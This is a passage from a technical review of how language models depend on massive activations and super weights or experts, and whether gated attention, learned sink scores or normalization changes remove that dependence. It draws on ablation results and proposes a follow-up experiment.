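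*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* points out that Qiu and colleagues' evidence covers only models of up to 15 billion parameters and texts of up to 128,000 tokens, well short of what companies now deploy. At 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on a long-text benchmark and the ungated one scored 31.7.

Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't seem to remove the outliers. Su and colleagues found the same super experts in the base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Fine-tuning with MacDrop made Llama-3-8B less dependent on its critical weights, but the method was designed to spread that dependence, not remove the spikes.

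### Whether the dependence disappears or moves

Most of these studies were done to make models easier to quantize or train, so they measured activations and perplexity. Nobody seems to have tested a model retrained without massive activations by finding and removing its most damaging single weight, so it is unknown whether such a model resists collapse.

The closest test is in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, which removed the super experts from two models. The models labeled online comments as insults, threats and so on, and were scored by F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

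| Model | Learned sink scores | Experts removed | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | No | 3 | 0.466 | 0.328 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Yes | 2 | 0.631 | 0.660 |

Qwen failed completely, scoring 0.328, which is what a model would get by never giving a label, while gpt-oss was unharmed. Among seven versions of gpt-oss with tuned prompts or prefixes, the largest drop was from 0.784 to 0.726.

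The attention measurements suggest why. In gpt-oss, the learned scores already took 13% to 70% of the attention in each layer before the super experts were removed. Removing those experts cut the first token's share from 12.5% to 1.1% in the layers that attend to the whole text, and nearly half of the freed attention went to the learned scores. In Qwen, nearly all the freed attention went to ordinary tokens.

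This is good evidence that learned sinks protect a model against the loss of its massive activations. But gpt-oss still has massive activations, so the result doesn't show what happens in a model without them. The models also differ in many other ways, and the study tested only one labelling task.

One experiment used only Qwen, which avoids comparing different models. The team trained a prefix, a set of 500 learned keys and values that each layer reads before the text. With one such prefix, Qwen had neither a massive activation nor a sink, and removing the super experts lowered F1 only from 0.807 to 0.803. So what precedes the text can determine whether Qwen depends on the super experts, even when its weights stay the same. But this prefix also raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from about 7 to 275, and when the team repeated the training from two other random seeds, the super experts stayed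 active.

Gemma-2 offers some indirect evidence, since it lost almost no performance when Oh and colleagues zeroed two whole matrices in the layer with its largest spike. But Gemma-2-2B degrades badly when its massive activations are set to zero, and Gemma-2-9B degrades badly without its start token.

If the dependence moves, the design of each replacement suggests where to look.

- **Learned sink scores.** Each score controls one head, while a super weight affects nearly every later layer. Losing one score should do little harm, although losing all of them could be disastrous.
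- **Output normalization.** A block can still write a fairly large value at one position through a large scaling factor, which would then be the parameter to remove.
- **Gates.** The work is spread over many weights, and a gate can't multiply a signal by more than 1. Damage to one gate weight should therefore stay limited, unless its input is itself an outlier.

*A Unified View* provides an example of an outlier that did move into the parameters. The study added a learned vector $\lambda$ that multiplies the residual stream just before normalization:

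$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\lambda \odot x)$$

In a mixture-of-experts model with about 24 billion parameters, this cut the largest activation from 1,960 to 988. But in a model with this change, one entry of $\lambda$ grew to 7.19, while the ordinary scaling factor applied afterwards at the same position was only 0.06. The model still used a large value to set the divisor and then suppressed that value, but the large value now came partly from a stored parameter. Resetting a single normalization factor to 1 was enough to collapse LLaMA-2-13B, so an obvious test would be to reset the 7.19 to 1 and see whether this model collapses too.

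A model that resists removal might not resist bit errors, since Guo and colleagues collapsed Gemma3-12B by flipping a single bit. Smaller activations should still limit the damage from milder errors.

The missing experiment would need few resources. Qiu and colleagues have released gated models, and a researcher could search one for candidate weights with the one-prompt method that Yu and colleagues used for super weights. The researcher would then zero the candidates one at a time and compare the worst perplexity with the worst from the same test on an ungated model trained on the same data. The search would also have to include normalization factors and gate weights, because the gated model might depend on those instead of on weights in the down-projections.
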